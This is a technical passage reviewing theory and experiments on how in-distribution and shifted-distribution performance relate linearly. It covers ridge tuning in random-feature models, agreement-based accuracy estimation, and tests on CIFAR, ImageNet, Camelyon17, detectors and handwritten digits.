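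Extra features reduce variance without changing what the model learns on average. The penalty also reduces variance, but it leaves more of each coefficient unlearned, particularly on the low-variance axes that become more important after the shift. Varying the number of features at two different fixed penalties would therefore give two different, approximately straight lines.

### Choosing the best penalty

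With infinitely many features and equal input scales, the best total penalty is σ_ε² for every shift, and Proposition 6.1 gives the resulting error. At this penalty, the factor in front of the remaining variance becomes 1, and B′ cancels from the error formula. What is left is T′, evaluated at the q that solves

q = c · (σ_ε² + T).

The in-distribution error is T at the same q. In the ReLU example, the noise variance of 0.01 is much smaller than the 0.363 that the activation function already adds, so the best penalty constant is (0.01 − 0.363)/4 = −0.088. This negative penalty cancels nearly all the implicit regularisation. It reduces the in-distribution error from 0.073 to 0.010 and the shifted error under p = 0 from 0.182 to 0.022.

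The ridgeless line, which connects models of different widths, predicts a shifted error of about 0.097 at an in-distribution error of 0.010. The tuned model is therefore far below this line, while the models with a positive penalty are above it. In this example, tuning the penalty produces effective robustness, which adding features cannot do.

With a noise variance of 1, the best constant is about 0.16. If the sample size or the noise level changes and each infinitely wide model uses its best penalty, the errors follow the same curve as in tuned linear ridge regression, because the two kinds of model are then equivalent.

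For finite N, the best penalty can depend on the shift, so the choice of tuning data matters. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared tuning the penalty on the training distribution with tuning it on the shifted one. They used the two-group family with λ = 4 and λ = 1/4, c = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, and considered only nonnegative penalties.

Tuning the penalty on shifted data removed the peak in the shifted error at N = n, and the error never rose as features were added. Tuning it on the training distribution still left a peak for sufficiently hard shifts, but moved it away from N = n. With a penalty tuned on the training distribution, a larger model can therefore do worse after the shift than a smaller one.

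The two penalties differ most for models with fewer features than examples (N < n), where hard shifts require a much larger penalty than the training distribution does. The difference is small when N > n and disappears as N/n goes to infinity. The two penalties appear to be equal at N ≈ 2n for every shift in this family, though Tripuraneni and colleagues have no explanation for this.

For very wide models, a researcher without labels from the shifted distribution can thus choose the penalty on in-distribution validation data and lose almost no performance under the shift. This assumes that the coefficients of β* are random with equal variance. As in linear ridge regression, the conclusion can fail when the signal lies mostly along directions that the shift amplifies or suppresses.

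## Agreement between pairs of models in the same settings

The accuracy line for a shift can be used to predict a model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, but finding the line requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and labels are often expensive. The agreement of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction, so measuring it requires no labels. If agreement followed the same line as accuracy, a researcher could fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate shifted accuracy.

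In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that on six shifts with a tight accuracy line, the agreement of pairs of neural networks also followed a line on probit axes, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For CIFAR-10.1, the slope and intercept were 0.857 and −0.205 for agreement, and 0.842 and −0.216 for accuracy. At 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts a shifted accuracy of 88.6%, and the accuracy line predicts 87.9%. Over all the networks tested on CIFAR-10.1, predictions from the agreement line were off by 1.17 points on average. Where accuracy followed no clear line, as on the tissue images of Camelyon17, agreement didn't either, so a loose agreement plot, which requires no labels, is a sign that accuracy may not follow a line.

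An older method uses the agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy, and its average error on CIFAR-10.1 was 5.98 points. The justification for this method requires calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. But calibration does not fully explain the method's performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement ranked performance better on microscope images of cells (rank correlation 0.979) than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (0.926), although calibration was much worse on the cell images.

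The 2022 experiments also included logistic regression, random forests and other simpler models. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, their agreement lines did not match the accuracy line, and the researchers concluded that the match was specific to neural networks. In their 2025 theory paper, Baek and colleagues show that the match can also occur for linear classifiers in the Gaussian class model.

### The agreement formula

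With two classes, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let z₁ and z₂ be the probits of their in-distribution accuracies. Dividing yθᵀx by its standard deviation gives z₁ plus a standard normal variable for the first classifier, and z₂ plus another for the second. The two noise variables have the correlation

ρ = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂),

which Baek and colleagues call the similarity score. Each classifier is right when its sum is positive, so

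agreement = Φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; ρ),

where Φ₂(s, t; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below s and t respectively. The first term is the probability that both classifiers are right, and the second that both are wrong.

A scale shift multiplies both probits by the slope m = α/γ and leaves ρ unchanged. Accuracy therefore stays exactly on the line, but agreement does not, because the probit of the sum above does not scale in proportion to z₁ and z₂. The agreement residual, which is the probit of the shifted agreement minus m times the probit of the in-distribution agreement, measures how far agreement is from the line.

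### One pair of classifiers

If m = 0.6 and both classifiers have a probit of 1, each has 84.1% in-distribution accuracy and 72.6% shifted accuracy, whatever their similarity score. The last column below gives the shifted accuracy that a researcher would predict from this pair alone, using a line through the pair's agreement and the point where both scores are 50%.

| Similarity score | In-distribution agreement | Shifted agreement | Shifted agreement on the accuracy line | Residual | Predicted shifted accuracy |
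|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 60.2% | 64.6% | −0.11 | 66.1% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 66.0% | 66.8% | −0.02 | 71.5% |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 72.7% | 69.9% | 0.08 | 75.6% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 0.26 | 79.4% |

The prediction is about one point too low at a score of 0.25. It is nearly seven points too high at 0.8, because two similar classifiers make many of the same mistakes and still agree after the shift makes both less accurate. As the score of two equally accurate classifiers approaches 1, the ratio of their agreement probits also approaches 1, for any value of m.

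At a score of zero, the two models make mistakes independently, and their agreement falls too fast under the shift. If their accuracies are A₁ and A₂, their agreement is ½ + 2(A₁ − ½)(A₂ − ½). For classifiers near chance, the shift multiplies both A₁ − ½ and A₂ − ½ by about m, so it multiplies agreement's distance from ½ by about m² instead of m.

Some similarity score between these extremes gives the right ratio. For classifiers near chance with a small similarity score ρ, agreement is about ½ + (z₁z₂ + ρ)/π. The shift changes z₁z₂ to m²z₁z₂, so the part above ½ is multiplied by m if ρ = m·z₁z₂. More accurate classifiers require a smaller multiple of z₁z₂. For the pair in the table, the right score is 0.31, not 0.6.

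### The grid search

Baek and colleagues mapped the acceptable scores numerically by evaluating the formula on a fine grid, with z₁ and z₂ from 0 to 2 (50% to 97.7% accuracy), similarity scores from −1 to 1, and slopes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. They counted a combination as acceptable if its residual was at most 0.05 in absolute value.

The region is wide for mild shifts, but it narrows and moves towards zero as m falls. For two classifiers with probits of 1, the acceptable scores range from 0 to 0.7 when m = 0.9, from about 0.18 to 0.43 when m = 0.6, and from about 0.06 to 0.20 when m = 0.2.

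They summarise the region for slopes between 0.2 and 0.9 by the interval

0.3 · z₁z₂ · (√m − 0.2) ± δ,

with δ = 0.1m − 0.1m²(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + 0.5m³. This formula shows the general trend but is not reliable as a guarantee. For the pair in the table, it gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.34, although the residual at a score of zero is more than twice the permitted size. A longer formula in their appendix gives 0.22 to 0.36, which does lie inside the acceptable range.

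### Why independently trained classifiers can fall in the region

Whether real pairs have acceptable scores depends on how training produces the weights. Baek and colleagues represent a partly trained classifier as a mixture,

θ = av + be, with a² + b² = 1,

where v is the direction of the most accurate linear classifier and e is a random direction perpendicular to it, drawn separately for each classifier. Both vectors have length 1. At a = 0, the classifier is a random starting point, and at a = 1 it is the best possible one. With unlimited data, logistic regression also ends at v, although its path there is not a straight line in general.

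If Σ is the identity, the probit of a mixture's accuracy is a times the best classifier's probit, z_best. The similarity score of two mixtures is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ · e₁ᵀe₂.

In high dimensions the second term is small, so ρ is close to a₁a₂ = z₁z₂/z_best². The typical score is therefore proportional to z₁z₂, as the right score is for classifiers near chance. The inequality used for random shift directions implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score differs from its mean by at most b₁b₂√(2 log(2/δ)/(d − 1)), where δ is now a probability.

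The experiments use d = 500 and a best classifier with a probit of 2, or 97.7% accuracy. Two mixtures with probits of 1 then have a = 0.5 and an average score of 0.25, as in the second row of the table. The standard deviation of the score is 0.034, so about 98% of such pairs are in the acceptable range for m = 0.6. For m = 0.2, the average score is above the acceptable range, so agreement no longer falls on the accuracy line.

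Larger shifts therefore require a more accurate best classifier, because the same two accuracies then correspond to less similar weights. For two classifiers with probits of 1, the ideal best accuracy is about 96.4% when m = 0.6 and 99.7% when m = 0.2. (Proposition 4.2 in the theory paper gives 99.2% for m = 0.6, because it uses the centre of the unreliable interval.)

Baek and colleagues also trained logistic classifiers by gradient descent from random starting weights, and their similarity scores had the same distribution as the mixtures' scores. The random start matters because two classifiers with the same e and the same accuracy would have identical weights and agree on every input. Ridge regression and ridge-penalized logistic regression each have a unique solution for a given training set, so two such models trained on the same examples share much of their estimation noise. This may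 be why agreement did not match accuracy for linear models in the 2022 experiments.

### Covariances dominated by a few directions

Under a scale shift, the shape of the covariance affects agreement but not the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues repeated the calculation with variances proportional to 1/k² on the k-th of 500 axes, which gives the first axis 61% of the total variance. Since the similarity score weights each axis by its variance, the scores of random pairs vary about as much as they would in two or three dimensions. Many scores fall outside the acceptable region, and agreement no longer follows a tight line, although accuracy still does. Baek and colleagues report the same association between fast-decaying variances and a loose agreement line for corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

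### Can agreement be on a line when accuracy is not?

An agreement line would be misleading if it could appear without an accuracy line. To examine this, Baek and colleagues consider general shifts, in which a classifier's shifted probit is mz plus an accuracy residual. They split the agreement residual into three parts:

- the residual that a pure scale shift would already produce,
- the change caused by the accuracy residuals of the two classifiers,
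- the change caused by a new similarity score, if the shift alters the shape of the covariance.

Theorem 5.1 concerns the second part. The slope m is that of the line through the best classifier and the point where both accuracies are 50%, so the best classifier has no accuracy residual. Let the classifier with the largest accuracy residual lie below the line, with in-distribution probit z_bad and residual −D. If the best classifier is also in the collection, then for some pair the second part has an absolute value of at least

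[2Φ(m√(z_best² − z_bad²)) − 1] · D.

The proof pairs the bad classifier with the best one. Agreement with a perfect classifier equals accuracy, so agreement with a very good classifier should fall nearly as far below the line as accuracy does. For z_best = 2, z_bad = 1 and m = 0.6, the factor in brackets is 0.70. With z_best = 3 it is 0.91, and it approaches 1 as the best classifier approaches perfect accuracy.

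The theorem is weaker than the guarantee against false positives that Baek and colleagues take it to be, because the other two parts can cancel the second. In the example with z_best = 2, the similarity score is 0.5 and the scale-shift part is about 0.07. If the score did not change, an accuracy residual of −0.09 would put this pair's agreement almost exactly on the line. The theorem also does not cover a collection whose largest residual belongs to a classifier above the line, which is the case of effective robustness.

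### Disagreement in random-feature regression

For squared error on ordinary axes, the intercept causes the mismatch. Lee and colleagues define the disagreement of two regression models as the average squared difference between their predictions. They distinguish three kinds:

- independent disagreement, where the models have different random features and different training samples,
- shared-sample disagreement, where they have different features but the same training sample,
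- shared-weight disagreement, where they have the same features but different samples.

Consider the independent case first. If two models are independent results of the same training procedure, the average squared difference between their predictions is twice the variance of one prediction. The bias cancels, because it is the same for both. In the ridgeless error formula for N above n, the variance consists of the second and third terms, so

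independent disagreement = 2 · (second term + third term).

If the models share a training sample, only the random features differ, and

shared-sample disagreement = 2 · third term.

Both expressions agree with the limits that Lee and colleagues derive by random matrix theory. N appears only in the factor n/(N − n) in the third term, as it does in the error, so changing the number of features moves both kinds of disagreement along straight lines with the same slope as the error line. The intercepts depend on the terms without N, which differ.

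The next table uses the earlier ReLU example with p = 0, c = 0.5 and label noise of variance 0.01.

| Quantity | Slope | Intercept | In-distribution value at N = 2n | Shifted value at N = 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.34 | 0.085 | 0.256 | 0.427 |
| Independent disagreement | 1.34 | 0.014 | 0.402 | 0.553 |
| Shared-sample disagreement | 1.34 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.490 |

Applying the shared-sample line to the in-distribution error gives a predicted shifted error of 0.343 at N = 2n, while the actual error is 0.427. The prediction is too low by the same 0.085 at every width above n. With infinitely many features, it is 0.098 instead of 0.182, missing almost half of the error. Disagreement contains no information about mistakes that both models share, and in this example the shift increases the bias from 0.05 to 0.15. Since the slope is correct, labelled shifted data for a single model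 would be enough to find the missing intercept.

A shift that also changes β* moves the error line but leaves disagreement as it was, so the missing intercept changes too.

### Which randomness the models must not share

The line is exact only if the two models' random features are independent. If the models share features, part of the variance that the features cause is common to both models and cancels from the difference. This part depends on N differently from n/(N − n), so the relation is no longer exactly linear. The bend is slight in the ReLU example, where the slope of shared-weight disagreement is 1.35 between N = 1.25n and N = 2n, and 1.38 between N = 2n and infinitely many features.

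Sharing the training sample preserves the line and makes its intercept zero. It also makes disagreement vanish as the number of features N grows, because a model with infinitely many features depends only on its training data. Disagreement does not vanish for independent models or for models that share only their weights, because their training samples differ.

The other conditions are the same as for the error line. With N below n, Lee and colleagues find no linear relation for any kind of disagreement. With a ridge penalty, the relation for independent and shared-sample disagreement is approximate, and their bound on the deviation has nearly the same form as the one for squared error. For shared-sample disagreement, the bound goes to zero as N grows, even at a fixed penalty. (The printed bound for independent disagreement omits the intercept, which it needs in order to agree with their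 exact result.)

Neural networks may not need this much independence. In the 2022 experiments, Baek and colleagues also compared checkpoints, copies of one network saved during training. Checkpoints share their starting weights and training data, so from the linear theory we would expect high similarity scores and an agreement line that is too steep. But the agreement line matched the accuracy line well. A refined estimate, which also uses each pair's distance from the agreement line, had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

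## Tests of the models' predictions on trained networks

The theory covers predictors that are linear in raw inputs or in fixed random features. A trained network is not linear in an image's pixels, but its last layer is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. Researchers have therefore checked the theory's conditions on both the pixels and these features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer.

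### Noise with the covariance of the images

Miller and colleagues expected noise with the same covariance as the images to give a tighter linear fit than isotropic noise of similar magnitude, because adding isotropic noise to photographs is not a scale shift. They tested the same models on CIFAR-10 test images with each kind of noise added. R² was 0.44 for isotropic noise and 0.93 for the matched noise.

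R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise, so the typical distance of a model from the fitted line fell from 75% to 26% of the overall spread of shifted scores. R² also depends on the slope, but a steeper slope alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the scatter around the line had stayed the same, the line would have had to be about four times as steep.

The result supports the theory because the researchers built the second test set to check a prediction. But they tested only one pair of corruptions, and most of the models were nonlinear in the pixels. Isotropic noise also contains much more fine detail than photographs do, and networks may differ in how much they rely on fine detail for reasons that a linear model doesn't capture.

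Matched noise may not give an exactly straight line even in theory. If the covariance comes from all images together, it includes the differences between classes as well as the variation within them. In the two-class model it is then Σ + μμᵀ instead of Σ. Adding noise with v times this covariance changes a probit of z to

z / √(1 + v + vz²).

Linear classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy still have equal shifted accuracy, but the relation between the two accuracies is a curve that flattens at high accuracy. For v = 1, an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1% falls to 71.8% under shift, and one of 97.7% falls to 79.3%. On probit axes, a straight line through the 84.1% point and the point where both accuracies are 50% would predict 87.6% instead of 79.3%. Some of the variation around the fitted line could therefore be due to curvature.

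The scale-shift condition also doesn't explain which other corruptions produce a linear relation. Artificial fog gives an R² of 0.990 on CIFAR-10, but no one has derived this linear fit from the covariance of foggy images. Miller and colleagues found that the linear fit is tighter on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every corruption, and they leave the reason as an open question.

### Networks that never trained on CIFAR-10

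Under a scale shift, the line does not depend on how a classifier obtained its weights, so a classifier trained on different data should lie on it too. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving CIFAR-10 images to networks trained only on ImageNet, restricting the possible answers to the matching classes without any further training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, these networks fell on a separate line, closer to the diagonal than the usual one. Two CLIP models, trained on captioned images, fell between the two lines.

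The difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 therefore does not act like a pure scale shift on all these networks. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on CIFAR-10 favours patterns that predict the label better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-10.2. The Gaussian class model can represent this with a shift that removes part of the class mean. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction, one feature has a signal of 1.5 on both distributions, and another has a signal of 0.8 that disappears after the shift. A classifier trained on the first distribution has weights close to aμ + bz, where μ is the class mean on that distribution and z is random estimation noise. In high dimensions, its shifted probit is about 0.78 times its in-distribution probit for any a and b, so all such classifiers follow one line. The accuracy of the best one falls from 95.5% to 90.7%. A classifier trained on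 other data that uses only the first feature has 93.3% accuracy on both distributions.

This example explains why networks trained on CIFAR-10 lie on a line that the other networks deviate from, but the size of the vanishing signal is invented. The real ImageNet networks also lost some accuracy, so something else must make CIFAR-10.2 somewhat harder for them.

Miller and colleagues found that when they trained ImageNet networks further on wildlife photographs, the strength of weight decay, a form of ridge penalty, affected the relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. For linear classifiers on shared features, this effect can occur under a shape shift but not under a scale shift.

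### Linear classifiers on the features of one network

The Gaussian class model assumes that all classifiers receive the same inputs. Networks with different features violate this assumption, even if the last layer of each is linear. In 2025, Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by training many linear classifiers on the fixed features of a single CLIP network. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a set of 19 artificial corruptions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives R² on probit axes for the corruptions with the largest and smallest differences between accuracy and agreement.

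| Corruption | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog, contrast and motion blur | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Gaussian noise gives an accuracy R² of 0.93 here, compared with 0.44 in Miller and colleagues' experiment. Shared features may be the main reason, but the two collections of models also cover different accuracy ranges. The CLIP classifiers' plotted accuracies run from 10%, the level of random guessing, to about 90%, and a wider range raises R² even if the scatter stays the same. With the same slope and scatter, the CLIP classifiers' probits would have to cover a range about four times as wide as those in Miller and colleagues' experiment to account for the whole difference.

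The linear theory predicts that agreement departs from the accuracy line when a few directions contain most of the variance. Baek and colleagues computed the average within-class covariance for every corruption. The variances decayed faster across directions for the six corruptions with the largest gaps between the two R² values in the table. The linear trend in agreement was also weakest for the largest shifts, as the theory predicts. But these are largely the same corruptions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of concentrated variance from the effect of shift size.

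The eigenvalues show how unequal the variances are after the corruption, but not whether the corruption preserved the directions of the class means or the shape of the covariance. The tight accuracy lines therefore do not directly test the scale-shift condition.

### Networks adapted to the shifted data

Kim and colleagues measured that condition in networks adapted to unlabelled test images. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation. Both values are computed from the training data, so they can be wrong after a shift. The simplest adaptation method replaces them with values computed from the shifted images. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the scale and offset of each normalised feature to make the network's predictions more confident.

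The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them under Gaussian noise. For each network, they used cosine similarity to compare the mean and covariance of each class's features before and after the shift. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors, or two matrices treated as vectors, differ only by a positive factor, so a scale shift in the last hidden layer would give 1 for both the means and the covariances.

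| Networks | Similarity of class means | Similarity of covariances | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalisation | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(Layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation across one image's features, so it needs no stored values. The text of the paper reverses the two R² values in the first row.)

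The linear relation between the accuracies gets tighter as the change in the features gets closer to a scale shift. For the batch-normalised networks, adaptation reduces the typical angle between the original and shifted class means from about 46° to 9°. Part of this alignment is built in, because adaptation gives each feature the overall mean and variance it had in training. But adaptation does not use labels, so it does not guarantee that the separate class means align.

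A covariance similarity of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while a classifier may rely on directions with very little. In the earlier example with two features, isotropic noise changed the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 5 and 1.25. Those two covariances have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the slopes of individual classifiers ranged from 0.45 to 0.89.

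A fairly tight line also doesn't require alignment. Kim and colleagues tested a method that changes only the last layer, so the features stay as misaligned as before. R² was still 0.80 for accuracy but only 0.46 for agreement.

### Predicting the slope from the features

Kim and colleagues predicted the slope as α/γ, estimating α and γ from the average change in size of the class means and covariances. They then compared this prediction with the slope of the line through the measured accuracies. In each row below, the adapted networks differ in one respect. The ± values are standard deviations across networks.

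| What varied | α/γ from the features | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, normalisation values replaced | 0.751 ± 0.075 | 0.758 |
| Architecture, TENT | 0.753 ± 0.072 | 0.778 |
| Learning rate | 0.759 ± 0.041 | 0.760 |
| Batch size | 0.831 ± 0.101 | 0.809 |
| Length of the original training | 0.782 ± 0.033 | 0.838 |

This is the most direct numerical test of the Gaussian slope on real networks. The predictions use no fitted parameters and are off by 0.02 on average. But the five fitted slopes are so similar that predicting 0.79 for all of them would have been off by only 0.03 on average. The test shows that α/γ is about the right size, but it gives much less evidence about whether α/γ tracks differences between slopes.

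A common line also requires all networks to have nearly the same α/γ, but the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.075 across architectures. For a two-class classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy, slopes one standard deviation below and above the average would give shifted accuracies of 86.7% and 91.3%. Scatter this large is hard to reconcile with an R² of 0.99 unless the networks cover a wide range of accuracies. Either the ratio of average sizes is a noisy estimate of each network's true slope, or some other property of the networks compensates for the differences.

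The theorem is also limited to two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten. With more than two classes, even a pure scale shift may not give a line. Suppose there are four classes, and a classifier can confuse cats only with dogs and cars only with trucks. One classifier is right 90% of the time on each pair. Another is right 99.9% of the time on one pair and 80.1% on the other, so its average is also 90%. If the shift multiplies every probit within a pair by 0.7, the first classifier falls to 81.5% and the second only to 85.4%. A tight line for ten classes therefore requires a further condition, such as equally accurate networks spreading their errors over the classes in similar ways.

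For shot noise on ImageNet, the adapted networks follow a clear line even though they still lose about 40 percentage points of accuracy, so the tight lines do not arise simply because adaptation removes the shift. Conversely, some networks adapted with a very small learning rate fell off the line for corrupted ImageNet images.

Adaptation had a similar effect on Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, where TENT raised the accuracy R² from 0.33 to 0.97. Miller and colleagues had earlier found that the scatter on these images remained after they averaged ten training runs of each model, and that pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the scatter considerably but did not remove it. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. These differences could change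 the means and variances of many features at once, in which case adapting the normalisation layers would correct much of the shift. This explanation is a conjecture, because Kim and colleagues report their feature comparison for noise on CIFAR-10 and not for the tissue images.

Another possible cause is that many images come from the same slide and resemble one another, so the test set contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few images, which made the shifted accuracies more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect. None of the models above includes dependence between test images, because they all use exact expected scores.

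Estimates of shifted accuracy from agreement between models were usually more accurate when the lines were tighter. On Camelyon17, the average error of one such estimate fell from 13.5 points without adaptation to 2.3 with TENT, and on CIFAR-10-C it fell from 5.9 to 0.8. On corrupted ImageNet images, replacing the normalisation values did not reduce the error, which went from 5.95 to 6.09 points.

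### Squared error in object detection

For squared error, the linear relation should hold on ordinary axes. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune and colleagues tested this on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph. They evaluated 13 publicly available detectors from six families, all trained on the COCO 2017 image collection, on both COCO and VOC 2012. They measured the mean squared error of the box coordinates, expressed as fractions of the image's height and width. They scored only the people that all the detectors found, so that each detector faced the same task.

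Every detector had a larger error on VOC, and the points lie roughly on a line. The researchers give no R², and 13 models, five of them versions of YOLOv5, can't firmly establish the shape of the relation. The researchers also left out people whom some detectors missed, which removes the cases where the shift hurt performance most.

To connect the result to their theory, LeJeune and colleagues examined the 512 features in YOLOv5's last hidden layer. On each collection, the 100 directions with the most variance contain about 96% of the total variance, so the features nearly lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. The subspaces for the two collections have a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means that they coincide. The square of this is 0.73, so a random vector in one subspace has on average 73% of its squared length inside the other. For two random subspaces of this size, the expected share is 100/512,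 or about 20%, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.44.

The overlap is far greater than chance, but the theorem for subspace shifts requires one subspace to contain the other completely, and here 27% of the squared length lies outside. The theorem's two alternative conditions concern β*, and subspace similarity does not test them. The theorem also assumes equal variances within each subspace, but the variances of the YOLOv5 features fall steeply from one direction to the next.

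An even larger gap is that the theorem describes linear models that share one set of features and differ only in their ridge penalty, while the 13 detectors have different features. LeJeune and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the theory applies best to models from the same family. A stronger test would keep the YOLOv5 features fixed, train last layers with different penalties, and compare the resulting slope with the slope computed from the two covariances.

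### Separate curves for handwritten digits

In the same paper, LeJeune and colleagues tested their curve for classification error. They trained networks to tell even from odd digits on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on ARDIS, a set of digits from Swedish church records. The task has two classes, as the theory requires, and people can easily read both sets, so the correct labelling rule is plausibly the same for both. They trained seven architectures eight times each and recorded accuracy on ARDIS when accuracy on MNIST validation data first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and again after 20 passes through the training data.

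They then fitted the theoretical curve to each architecture's points by adjusting its two parameters, u and k/g. The parameter u represents the signal in directions absent from training, and k/g represents how much more the shift amplifies estimation noise than signal. The curves fit most architectures well but fit ResNet50 badly.

A good fit is easy to get because the curve has two free parameters and is fitted to only six points per architecture. The first point provides little evidence, since the theoretical curve passes through 50% on both axes whatever the parameters. Nobody measured u or k/g in the networks' features, so the fit shows that the curve is flexible enough to describe the data. Fitting the parameters to the early points and predicting the later ones would have been a harder test.

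The theoretical curve always rises, but several networks became less accurate on ARDIS as their MNIST accuracy approached 90%, with the largest dip in ResNet50. LeJeune and colleagues attribute this to changes in the features during training, whereas the theory assumes fixed features. Under that assumption, early stopping would change only the last layer and move a model along its curve. Changes in the features also change the covariances, which moves the model to a different curve.

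The theory allows a separate curve for each architecture, since each computes its own features. The common line for CIFAR-10 networks is therefore harder to explain, because very different features must give nearly the same relation between the two accuracies. LeJeune and colleagues suggest that slanted and ornamented digits, which are more common in ARDIS, amplify some features relative to others, but they do not measure this effect.

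### Slopes above and below 1 on ImageNet

The random-feature model predicts that as a model grows, its squared error changes more on shifted data than on in-distribution data if the shift is hard, and less if it is easy. This holds for models with more features than training examples, no ridge penalty and equal input scales. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the prediction with published accuracies of ImageNet classifiers on two shifted test sets: greyscale versions of the images, on which the classifiers do worse, and images whose labels human annotators agreed on most, which are easier. The slope of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy is above 1 for the greyscale images and below 1 for the easier ones, and they call the similarity to their theoretical plot "striking".

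The comparison is only qualitative, as the paper says. It gives no slopes for the ImageNet lines and derives none from the images. The terms "hard" and "easy" also change meaning. In the theory, they describe how the variance changes along each axis of the training covariance, while for the ImageNet test sets they describe whether the images are harder or easier to classify.

A more serious problem is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which alone can produce the same pattern on ordinary axes. Suppose one shift lowers every classifier's probit by 0.3 and another raises it by 0.3. Both lines then have a slope of 1 on probit axes. On ordinary axes, the slope at 75% in-distribution accuracy is 1.17 for the harder test set and 0.78 for the easier one. Better models lose less on the harder set and gain less on the easier one because they are closer to the maximum. Squared error has no such maximum,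 so the random-feature slopes must have a different cause.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also cite the reproduced test sets of Recht and colleagues. These are harder than the originals, and their slopes on ordinary axes are above 1, as predicted. On probit axes, however, both slopes are below 1. The theory concerns squared error, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice of axes for accuracy.
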